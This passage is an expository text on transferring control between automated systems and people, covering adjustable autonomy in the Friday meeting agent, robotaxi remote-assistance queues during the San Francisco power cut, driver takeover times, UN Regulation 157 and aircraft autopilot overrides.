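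Sometimes the machine should not take the decision back at all. If delay in the example caused a steady loss of 4 per minute, waiting would always gain more than it lost, so the machine should leave the decision with the person however long they stayed silent. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of an answer stays constant and the loss per minute does not grow, a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting.

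That result assumes that the machine learns nothing from silence, which is rarely true. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the person has gone home and will never reply. Each silent minute makes this more likely, and the best time limit in the original example falls from 6 minutes to just under 4. A machine that can detect whether the person is at a desk, as Friday could to some extent, should therefore do better than one with only a clock.

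### Buying time

At minute 6, the machine in the example could also postpone the deadline, so that the penalty for delay starts again from zero. This would restore its initial prospect, worth 12.5, so postponing is better than acting alone if the penalty for postponing is less than 12.5.

The same reasoning applies six minutes later, and again six minutes after that. If every postponement carries the same penalty, the calculation will always favor one more. This could plausibly lead to a meeting being moved almost 50 times, although the Friday agent that did so was following a learned rule and made no such calculation. Scerri and colleagues increased the penalty with each postponement, since each one annoys the other participants more than the last, and set it so high that Friday would in effect never make a fourth.

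Postponing the deadline for a reply is most useful when the person is moderately likely to answer, because someone who replies quickly doesn't need the extra time and someone who is unlikely to reply at all probably won't use it. Scerri and colleagues show that any number of postponements can be optimal, depending on the penalties and reply times.

### Choosing the next step as things change

A fixed sequence cannot adjust if the user leaves the office halfway through. Scerri and colleagues therefore had Friday choose its steps with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. The designer lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. An algorithm then computes the action in each state with the highest expected total reward, including rewards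 and penalties from later steps.

The simplest state records who has the decision, whether they have answered and what time it is. The machine can give the decision to someone, wait, or gain time. If it asks or waits, an answer arrives before the next time step with a probability derived from $p_H(t)$, and otherwise the machine receives a penalty for the delay. Gaining time has its own penalty and moves the clock back. An answer ends the process and earns a reward equal to the quality of that person's decision. The version for meetings also tracked the user's location and had 2,800 states for each meeting. One plan it produced was to ask the user, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user had not replied.

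Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of simple strategies in typical situations. The values below come from their model, which uses estimated reply times and assumes that the harm from delay grows exponentially.

| | Act alone | Ask, no time limit | Ask, then act alone | Ask, postpone, then act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user an active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
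| Large meeting, user a passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | about −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The absurdly large loss comes from the exponential assumption and shouldn't be taken literally. Comparing the rows is more informative. Asking nearly triples the value of the decision when the user is easy to reach and matters to the meeting, but adds nothing when the user is hard to reach and the meeting can go ahead without them.

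Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without being told to. None of the four serious failures recurred. The remaining mistakes were typically requests made a few minutes earlier than necessary.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The users included the system's designers, no comparison group used the old version over the same months, and Scerri and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from subjective feedback whether a decision was the best one. Some users also adapted to the system by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

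To see whether the approach would be useful outside their office, they generated random combinations of decision-makers, reply times and penalties. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred the decision more than once. When delay did little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When delay did great harm, it was to give that party a brief chance to decide before the machine acted. Longer sequences of transfers were most common when delay did moderate harm.

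Varying how much harm Friday's model assigned to keeping colleagues waiting showed that Friday asked most often when that harm was moderate. When the harm was low, a mistake mattered little, so Friday acted alone. When it was very high, Friday could not risk an unanswered question, so it again acted alone, even though its decisions were poor. A machine that follows this reasoning may ask least when delay does the most damage. Users could guard against this by forbidding particular actions. Some, for example, required Friday to ask them in situations where they knew they would always reply.

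### Asking early and asking late

A machine can also choose when to make its first request. Waiting gives it more information about the problem and may show that it doesn't need help, but leaves the person less time to respond.

Suppose a driverless lorry picks up signs of a road closure ten minutes ahead. One time in five the closure is real, and the lorry can tell for certain only when it is two minutes away. Answers again take five minutes on average. If the lorry asks at ten minutes in 100 such cases, it makes 100 requests, 80 of them false alarms, and gets an answer in time for about 17 of the 20 real closures. If it waits until two minutes, it makes only 20 requests but gets an answer in time for about 7. Asking early gains about 11 timely answers for 80 extra requests, which is worthwhile if the benefit of one timely answer outweighs the burden of about seven and a half requests.

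A lorry depends on its fallback when nobody answers its request for help. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries in the United States, told Senator Edward Markey that its lorry would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A machine with a better fallback can wait longer before requesting help.

Friday could wait before asking for much the same reason, because people judge better whether they will be on time as the meeting approaches. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the US, tends to have its cars ask sooner. They may ask even when they could confidently proceed, and according to Waymo's reply to the senator they resolve the vast majority of their questions before a person answers. An unnecessary request therefore delays the car very little. It also takes little of a person's time if they have not yet started on the question and there are enough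 people to handle the requests.

### Many machines and few people

Driverless services rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a vehicle information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself. Waymo's cars can reject the advice. Tesla's assistants may also briefly drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph, when everything else has failed, according to the company's reply to the senator. Because the vehicles otherwise drive themselves, one person can support many of them, as long as they don't all need help at once.

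If 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once every two hours, and each request occupies a person for one minute, the 500 requests an hour would keep 8.3 people continuously busy. Nine people could handle the average load, but requests bunch together by chance. If requests arrive independently and vary in length, standard queueing theory predicts that with nine people about three quarters of requests have to queue and the average wait is over a minute. With 12 people, fewer than one in five have to queue and the average wait is about three seconds. The three extra people give the team more idle time, and this spare capacity keeps waits short when requests bunch together.

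Twelve people can handle at most 720 requests an hour. If every vehicle starts asking ten times as often, 5,000 requests arrive each hour and 4,280 of them go unanswered. If the surge ends after an hour and the vehicles keep their requests open, the 12 people would need more than 19 hours to clear the backlog while also handling the normal 500 requests an hour. The calculation for ordinary days fails here because it assumes that requests are independent, whereas a storm or a power cut affects every vehicle in the area at once.

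A backlog also changes what each machine should do. If the average answer takes 30 minutes instead of 5, the machine in the earlier example should give up after one minute, by which time it has only a 3% chance of having received a reply, so it might as well not ask. Each request also delays everyone else's, so asking does more harm when the queue is longer. A machine that always uses the same threshold for asking will ask far too often in an emergency, when the queue is long.

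Designers can reduce the number of requests or the work each one takes. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) let people guide pavement robots by typing an instruction or drawing a rough path on the video, while the robots handle the detailed steering. They report over 44% fewer takeovers than with a comparable system. If that reduction carried over to the example, the normal load would fall from 8.3 people to 4.7. The surge would still bring 2,800 requests an hour, nearly four times what 12 people could answer.

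Another approach is to keep slow answers from delaying everything else. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended transfer-of-control strategies to many drones supervised by a few people. A small program carries each coordination decision around the group to find a person who can make it, and makes the decision itself if the planned sequence calls for that. The results were preliminary. Combining questions may also help, since one person who confirms that the traffic lights are out across a district could answer the same question for every car there.

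### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm before proceeding. During that Saturday's power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but confirmation requests rose sharply and a backlog delayed the answers. Some cars waited in streets that were already jammed and made the congestion worse. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

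City officials had trouble reaching Waymo. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the chief executive did not confirm by text until 8:24 p.m. that the reported locations were clear. If requests are answered in order of arrival, a stationary car that is holding up a fire engine gets no priority over one that is merely late.

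CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions. It also reports that the mobile network failed, so cars lost contact with their base, whereas Waymo's account mentions only the backlog of requests. Both problems may have contributed. Hiring more assistants shortens the queue but doesn't help a car that cannot send its request. In either case, a car needs a plan for what to do when no answer comes.

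Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same number for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one assistant for about 43 cars. That is roughly twice as many assistants per car as in the example above, and it was still not enough. Waymo sends each request only to assistants with the right certification, so fewer than 70 people may have been able to help with any particular question.

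Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the requests. It began sending its cars information about local power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and expand its training for firefighters and police. Giving the cars more context makes sense if they were already handling these junctions well, and 7,000 crossings suggest that they mostly were. But the requests were added as a safety check, so they presumably caught some errors. In its account, Waymo does not report how often a person's reply changed what a car did, and without that figure outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up.

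### What regulators have asked about remote assistance

Within days, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal regulation of remote operations, including a requirement for backup capacity in catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). In the same article, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

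In February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies that operate driverless vehicles. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, none of them would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo replied that the number of requests was not material to judging its driving system, and that requests per mile had fallen considerably over time. A car that often asks for help may not be a worse driver, particularly if it asks out of caution. But judging whether 70 people are enough requires knowing the request rate, how long each request takes and how far the rate can rise in an emergency.

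The senator's report gives more attention to latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. Reported one-way averages range from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and no federal standard sets a limit. A delay of a few tenths of a second could matter if it leaves the assistant with an outdated view of a moving scene, but it matters much less to a car that has stopped at a junction and is waiting for an assistant to become free. Waymo told the senator that advice reaches a car within "a matter of seconds" on average, but one evening of long delays would barely change an average taken over ordinary weeks.

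Fast answers can also be wrong. The report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office has announced legislation on where assistants may work, their qualifications, latency and reporting.

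California acted sooner. Rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 set standards for remote assistants' qualifications and training, and require companies to report immobilised vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, adds that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, which addresses the city's difficulty in reaching Waymo. Training should improve the assistants' answers but does not increase the number of people available to answer. The department's new power to restrict the size of a company's fleet is more relevant to the queue, because it could limit the fleet to the number of vehicles that the company's assistants can support.

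Groups of Waymo cars have since caused trouble again. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company suspended service in the city in November when several cars could not get through flooded streets. Waymo plans staffing using expected mileage and request rates by city and time of day. Such a forecast can account for a public holiday, but it cannot predict a substation fire.

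## The steps of handing control to a person, and the time they take

A remote assistant may have a queue of vehicles to deal with, whereas a driver or pilot on board can respond at once. But the person on board usually has to take the controls of a moving vehicle, often within seconds. A well-designed handover goes through these steps:

1. The machine detects that it has reached a limit, or soon will.
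2. It issues a takeover request.
3. The person stops doing anything else, looks at the situation and works out what to do.
4. The person acknowledges the request by doing something that the machine can recognise, such as taking hold of the wheel while watching the road.
5. The machine releases control.
6. Each side confirms to the other that the person now has control.
7. If the person has not taken over in time, the machine carries out its fallback.

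The machine should keep control until the person has acknowledged the request. If it gives up control earlier, nobody is in control while the person reacts, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres every second. The machine therefore has to send the request before it reaches its limit. This is fairly easy when the limit is the end of a motorway, which a map shows well in advance. It is much harder when a sensor fails without warning, because the machine then needs enough spare equipment to carry on for several seconds. If the machine does not detect the problem, it neither makes a request nor starts its fallback.

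### What the request has to convey

The person needs to know that they must take over, how much time they have, what has gone wrong and what the machine is still doing. For example, a symbol for missing lane markings shows a driver where to look, and they can guess that they need to steer first, whereas a driver who hears only a chime has to search the whole scene for the problem.

Explanations take time to absorb, and the person may have very little. A sensible compromise is to give the instruction first, through a signal that is hard to miss, and show the reason in a form the person can understand at a glance.

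Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants to find out what makes drivers take over faster or slower. In direct comparisons, which come from very few studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request used sound or vibration than when it was only visual. In a statistical model of the whole data set, the estimated benefit of sound was about half a second, which is still a good reason not to rely on a visual request alone.

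Signals that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers take over faster. Zhang and colleagues point out that such signals could still improve the quality of drivers' responses, which takeover time doesn't measure.

### Why both sides have to confirm

When two pilots share a cockpit, both may believe that they are flying and make conflicting inputs, or each may believe that the other is flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration teaches a three-part exchange to prevent both mistakes. The pilot who is flying says "you have the flight controls", the other takes hold and replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls".

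The pilot who offers control doesn't know whether the other has heard until the other replies. That pilot then doesn't know whether the reply got through, so the first pilot repeats the offer. Further messages would add little, because whoever speaks last can never be sure that the other has heard. The remaining doubt is fairly harmless because the first pilot keeps flying until the reply arrives. If the reply is lost, both pilots are briefly on the controls, rather than neither.

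A car can copy the exchange pilots use to hand over control. The car's takeover request serves as the offer, the driver's grip and gaze as the reply, and a change in the display as the final confirmation. The reply is the weak part because the car has to infer from its sensors that the driver has accepted control, whereas a pilot would say so aloud.

### Air France 447

On Air France Flight 447, the request for help came at the same moment that the machine released control. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight (2012). On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and without reliable speeds the autopilot and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched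 to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

An alarm sounded, and the cockpit display listed systems that had stopped working but not the common cause, which was that the airspeed readings were wrong. One co-pilot said he had the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

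The aircraft was flying steadily when the autopilot disconnected, and it would probably have stayed steady if the pilots had kept its pitch and engine power roughly the same. But the time budget was zero, so they had to act before they understood the problem. The stall warning then added to the confusion, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

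It was also unclear which of the two co-pilots had control. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, one said a few words and took over, but the other took the controls back almost immediately without saying so.

The abrupt handover does not fully explain the accident, because other crews had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way and kept control. The BEA also pointed to the pilots' lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, a gap of the kind Bainbridge had warned about in 1983. Still, a message that the airspeed was unreliable would have directed the pilots to the existing procedure for that fault.

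### How long drivers take

The studies that Zhang and colleagues combined reported 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Near the lower end, participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. At the upper end, they had a 60-second countdown.

The table shows their model's predicted change in the mean when one condition changes at a time. In the baseline case, the situation is urgent, the request uses sound, and the car is at level 3 or above. The driver is looking at something other than the road but has nothing in their hands.

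| Condition | Mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 |
| Little urgency | 3.43 |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 |
| Driver holding a device | 2.71 |
| Request without sound | 2.66 |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 |
| No visual task | 1.95 |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 |
| Level 2 car, whose driver should be watching the road | 1.62 |

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time. People who have more time use more of it, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore depends on how fast drivers choose to respond as well as how fast they can. Designers cannot treat it as a fixed human limit, because it changes with the time drivers are given.

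Holding a device delays the takeover more than looking at one, probably because the driver has to put the device down and move their arms. Direct comparisons put the delay at 1.33 seconds, more than twice the model's estimate, so it is clear that holding a device slows drivers, but not by how much. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously or become less absorbed in other tasks.

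Drivers also took over about a second faster the second time they received a request. This is a reason to distrust the averages, since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. A driver who has owned a car for months without receiving a takeover request is likely to be slower than a participant on their fourth trial.

### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

A time budget equal to the mean takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers. Takeover times also have a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in much less than half a second but some people take a very long time. The following invented example compares two groups of drivers, the second of which might be holding phones. It uses a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data of this shape.

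| Time budget | Share too slow (mean 3 s, standard deviation 1.5 s) | Share too slow (mean 4 s, standard deviation 2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% | 65% |
| 5 seconds | 9% | 24% |
| 7 seconds | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 1.5% |

In the example, raising the mean by a third makes drivers more than five times as likely to miss a ten-second limit, because the standard deviation also rises by a third. Zhang and colleagues found that the two tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. They do not explain why, but the lower limit on human reaction times probably contributes. People's fastest possible responses can't slow down much, so the mean rises mostly when people take longer to look up, put something down or decide what to do, and they differ widely in how long that takes. Spare time probably adds to the spread, since some drivers use it and others respond at once.

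The correlation makes the mean somewhat useful as a warning sign, but the mean cannot show how many drivers are dangerously slow. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data are unsuitable for setting a safe time budget. The data also omit the worst outcomes, because participants who never responded had no takeover time to average.

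### Hands on the wheel

Measurements of takeover time depend on when researchers stop timing. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and describes two conventions. Some researchers stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the driver's first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

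Liang and colleagues prefer the later point. They cite findings that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly varies between situations, possibly because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. If drivers grab the wheel equally fast in simple and complicated situations, grabbing it is weak evidence that they have understood the situation.

A deliberate input is better evidence of understanding, but it isn't proof either. A startled driver may steer sharply before checking the next lane, and this would count as a fast takeover. Several of the studies in the earlier meta-analysis found quick but hazardous braking or steering when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues review, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers seven seconds to respond. The drivers took 2.89 seconds on average but had low situation awareness.

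A car can reduce this uncertainty by tracking the driver's eyes, which shows whether the driver has looked at the road but not whether they have noticed a motorcycle in the mirror. Designers can therefore require the driver to hold the wheel and look at the road before the car releases control, but they should also leave time for the driver to work out what is happening.

### Simulators and real roads

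Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator because they feel less at risk. The researchers are more confident in the direction of the effects, such as the delay from holding a phone, than in the exact number of seconds.

Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected from four vehicle manufacturers. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across the manufacturers. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

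Companies that test automated cars usually employ trained drivers to watch the road and intervene, a task closer to supervising a level 2 car than to reading in a level 3 car. Their response times therefore do not show that ordinary drivers need only a second or so. The comparison mixes the effect of a real road with the effects of training and attention. To separate them, researchers would need to time ordinary owners as they look up from a phone and take over on a real motorway, and such data are scarce.

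### How much time to give

A driver who makes a first deliberate input still has to finish the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into two parts:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}.$$

The buffer is extra time that the designer adds so that the driver can steer or brake without rushing. It also covers errors in predicting the takeover time. Across studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues find an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. The recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

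The six-second figure is less certain than it seems. In eight of the eleven studies listed, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. If researchers test four and seven seconds and find that seven works better, they have shown that four is too short, but not when extra time stops helping. The studies also judged success by different standards. One recommended 10 seconds for a takeover that was both safe and efficient, while in another, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

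According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve as the time budget rises above the takeover time, then get worse when the budget becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the decline, and Liang and colleagues describe the relationship only qualitatively.

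They conclude that cars should adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation. If a camera showed the driver holding a phone in dense traffic, for example, the car would ask earlier. This makes sense for events that the car can foresee, but the car cannot give eight seconds' notice of an obstacle that its sensors detect four seconds away. It could slow down in advance when the driver is distracted, or have sensors with a longer range. Prediction is also likely to be least reliable for very slow responses, which matter most but are rare in the data.

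### UN Regulation 157 as a complete protocol

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns these considerations into rules that carmakers must meet. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which are level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane. The next version raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW.

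The regulation's name for a takeover request is a "transition demand". Its timing depends on whether the event that prompts it is known in advance. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the car must make the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the event. The same applies to a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.

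| Time after the request begins | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The car gives a visual signal plus sound, vibration or both, and keeps driving |
| Within 4 seconds | The car makes the warning stronger and adds a physical cue, such as vibration |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | The car begins its fallback if the driver has not taken over |
| During the fallback | The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
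| After stopping | The system switches off, and the driver must restart the car before using it again |

The regulation's term for this fallback is "minimum risk manoeuvre". The driver normally gets at least ten seconds before it begins, but after a severe failure the car may begin it immediately.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. A car that keeps its speed for those ten seconds would have to request a handover at least 520 metres before a planned event. But the regulation requires a forward sensor range of only 150 metres at that speed, which is about four seconds of travel, so the driver can't be relied on to avoid a load that has just fallen off a lorry. The car has to brake or swerve by itself, as the regulation requires when a collision is imminent. The ten seconds are useful mainly for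 problems that the car can cope with for a while, such as worsening rain.

The rules also distinguish a driver who is available from one who is attentive. While the system is driving, the car must confirm that the driver could take over, using at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and head movements. If these signs are missing, the car gives a warning, and at most 15 seconds later it issues a takeover request. If a driver falls asleep, the car may therefore take 55 seconds or more to begin stopping. It is still driving itself during that time, so the delay is dangerous only if something else goes wrong.

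Under the United Nations text, a driver can take over in response to a request by taking hold of the wheel, but the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive. Looking mainly at the road or the mirrors counts as being attentive, although it does not ensure that the driver has understood the scene.

Other parts of the protocol are weaker. The request must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, which makes the required action clear, but the rules on its content don't require a reason for the request. The final confirmation can be a light going out, with no further sound if the request already used one, and people notice a missing signal less readily than a new one. The car must suspend entertainment on its own screens when it issues a request, but a film on the driver's phone will keep playing. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever takeovers can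 be urgent.

The fallback is not entirely safe either. A car that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre will stop in its own lane, where other traffic may hit it. A car that can change lanes should look for a better place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. After a severe failure, the car may no longer be able to comply with the regulation, which then requires only that it aim to make a safe transfer of control possible. Manufacturers must declare which failures they count as severe, and an independent technical service assesses their strategies for handling them.

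### Newer rules and fewer cars

The version of Regulation 157 with these timings has applied since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises a supplement that dealt mainly with lane changes. The Council of the EU then listed Regulation 157 among nearly 100 regulations that the UN's vehicle forum might modify in June 2026.

At that June meeting the forum also approved broader rules for automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible working party as expecting January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the new UN regulation, since Regulation 157 also took effect seven months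 after its adoption in June 2020.

The new regulation, number 185, relies less on fixed tests. According to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring of cars in use and on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. This could suit handovers, because no single number of seconds fits every driver and situation. But it makes the assessors' job harder. They can check a ten-second rule with a stopwatch, but they need data and expertise to judge whether a manufacturer has properly estimated how long its slowest drivers need to take over.

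Few level 3 cars will be on sale under either set of rules, because BMW and Mercedes-Benz are both pulling back from that level. Regulation 157 requires cars to record each takeover request, its cause and how the driver responded. A large fleet could have supplied the evidence that simulators don't provide, but with so few cars, researchers will probably have to wait for it.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

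Nuclear engineers give people much more time. Their safety analyses often don't count on any operator action during the first 30 minutes of an accident, so the automatic systems must be able to keep the reactor safe by themselves for that long. Operators may still act sooner. For the EPR, a reactor that French and German companies designed, the 30 minutes begin with the first significant information in the control room, and the analysis allows an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. Some countries accept shorter times for particular actions.

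It is useful to start timing when the operators receive the information, because they can't begin to diagnose a fault that their instruments don't show. The pilots of Air France 447 never received a usable explanation, so timing that began with one would never have started.

Thirty minutes is 180 times the minimum in Regulation 157. Part of the difference is physical, because automatic systems can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds. The main task afterwards is to remove the remaining heat, which engineers can automate for long periods. The convention also has drawbacks, since the plant needs extra equipment that works without people, and an operator can still act early on a wrong diagnosis.

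A car that can stop safely does not need to keep going for half an hour. Applying the nuclear approach to driving would mean designing the car to reach a safe place without relying on the driver, even after a severe failure. Such a car would be at level 4 within its operating limits. It might still ask the driver to take over so that the journey could continue more conveniently, but the occupants' survival would not depend on the driver's response.

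## How a person takes control from a machine

A car that has issued a takeover request only has to check that the driver has responded. An override comes without notice, so the machine first has to detect that a person wants control, then hand it over while the system is in a state the person can manage.

### How a machine recognises an override

The clearest way for a person to signal that they are taking control is to press a dedicated button, such as the one on an airliner's controls that disconnects the autopilot, but they have to remember it and reach it. In an emergency, people tend to use the controls they would use without automation, such as the brake pedal, the steering wheel or the control column that raises and lowers an aircraft's nose. Designers therefore often make the automation disengage when someone applies enough force to one of these controls.

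Someone then has to choose how much force counts as an override. In an invented example, accidental knocks on a steering wheel average 1 newton-metre of twisting force, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A driver's first deliberate turn averages 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and both follow a normal distribution. The driver knocks the wheel 100 times for every deliberate override. A needless disengagement has a penalty of 1, and an override that the car fails to recognise has a penalty of 100.

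| Threshold (newton-metres) | Knocks that disengage the car | Deliberate turns that fail to | Cost per 100 knocks and one override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% | 2% | 18 |
| 2 | 2% | 7% | 9 |
| 2.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 16 |
| 4 | almost none | 69% | 69 |

A threshold of 2 is the best of these. At 1.5, bumps disengage the automatic steering too often, and at 4 most drivers have to struggle against it. This choice depends heavily on how harmful each kind of error is assumed to be. A needless disengagement does little harm only if the driver notices it, because otherwise nobody is steering. A car with a low threshold therefore needs an unmistakable signal that the automatic steering has disengaged.

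Measuring how long a push lasts, as well as how strong it is, helps tell a deliberate override from an accidental knock, since most knocks are brief. UN Regulation 157 requires the steering threshold in level 3 cars to include both a force and a duration. But waiting to measure duration delays every genuine override.

The machine also has to interpret the end of an input. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, ask what it should mean when someone in a self-driving car stops pressing the accelerator. The person may want to slow down or may want the car to control the speed again.

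An override can fail if it lasts only while the person holds the control. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, which mainly concerns a different accident, describes a Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti in 1993. The automatic system began to abandon the landing and add thrust, but the pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and continued. During the landing, one lever slipped from his hand and moved to full thrust, and the aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries.

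### What an override should leave behind

People override machines for different purposes, and each purpose calls for a different state afterwards.

| What the person does | Example | What the override should leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the machine | Halts a robot arm | A stable machine that stays stopped until someone restarts it |
| Vetoes a proposed action | Rejects a stock order before the software places it | No order, and no identical proposal a minute later unless something has changed |
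| Corrects one action | Changes the quantity in the order | The new quantity in every later step, with the usual settings unchanged for the next order |
| Takes over fully | Disconnects the autopilot | Every control that affects the task in the person's hands, with no hidden input from the machine |
| Reverses a completed decision | Cancels an order that the supplier has received | The earlier situation, or the nearest thing to it, including for other people whom the decision affected |

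A full takeover can be dangerous if the machine has been compensating for a problem. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in its rightmost engine near San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot kept the aircraft from turning by lowering the left wing, and the pilots, who were watching their falling airspeed, did not realise how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected it to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived about 32,000 feet before he regained control. The autopilot disconnected as it should have, but the aircraft had been stable only while the autopilot was correcting it. A display of the size of the correction could have prepared the captain for the force he would need.

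Reversing a decision is often the hardest kind of override because the decision may already have had effects. Schmidt and Herrmann accept that users cannot always undo an action, and suggest that designers help them reverse its impact instead. If software has ordered goods that the supplier has already sent, for example, somebody has to arrange a return. A short delay before the software places an order would let the person veto it, which is usually much easier.

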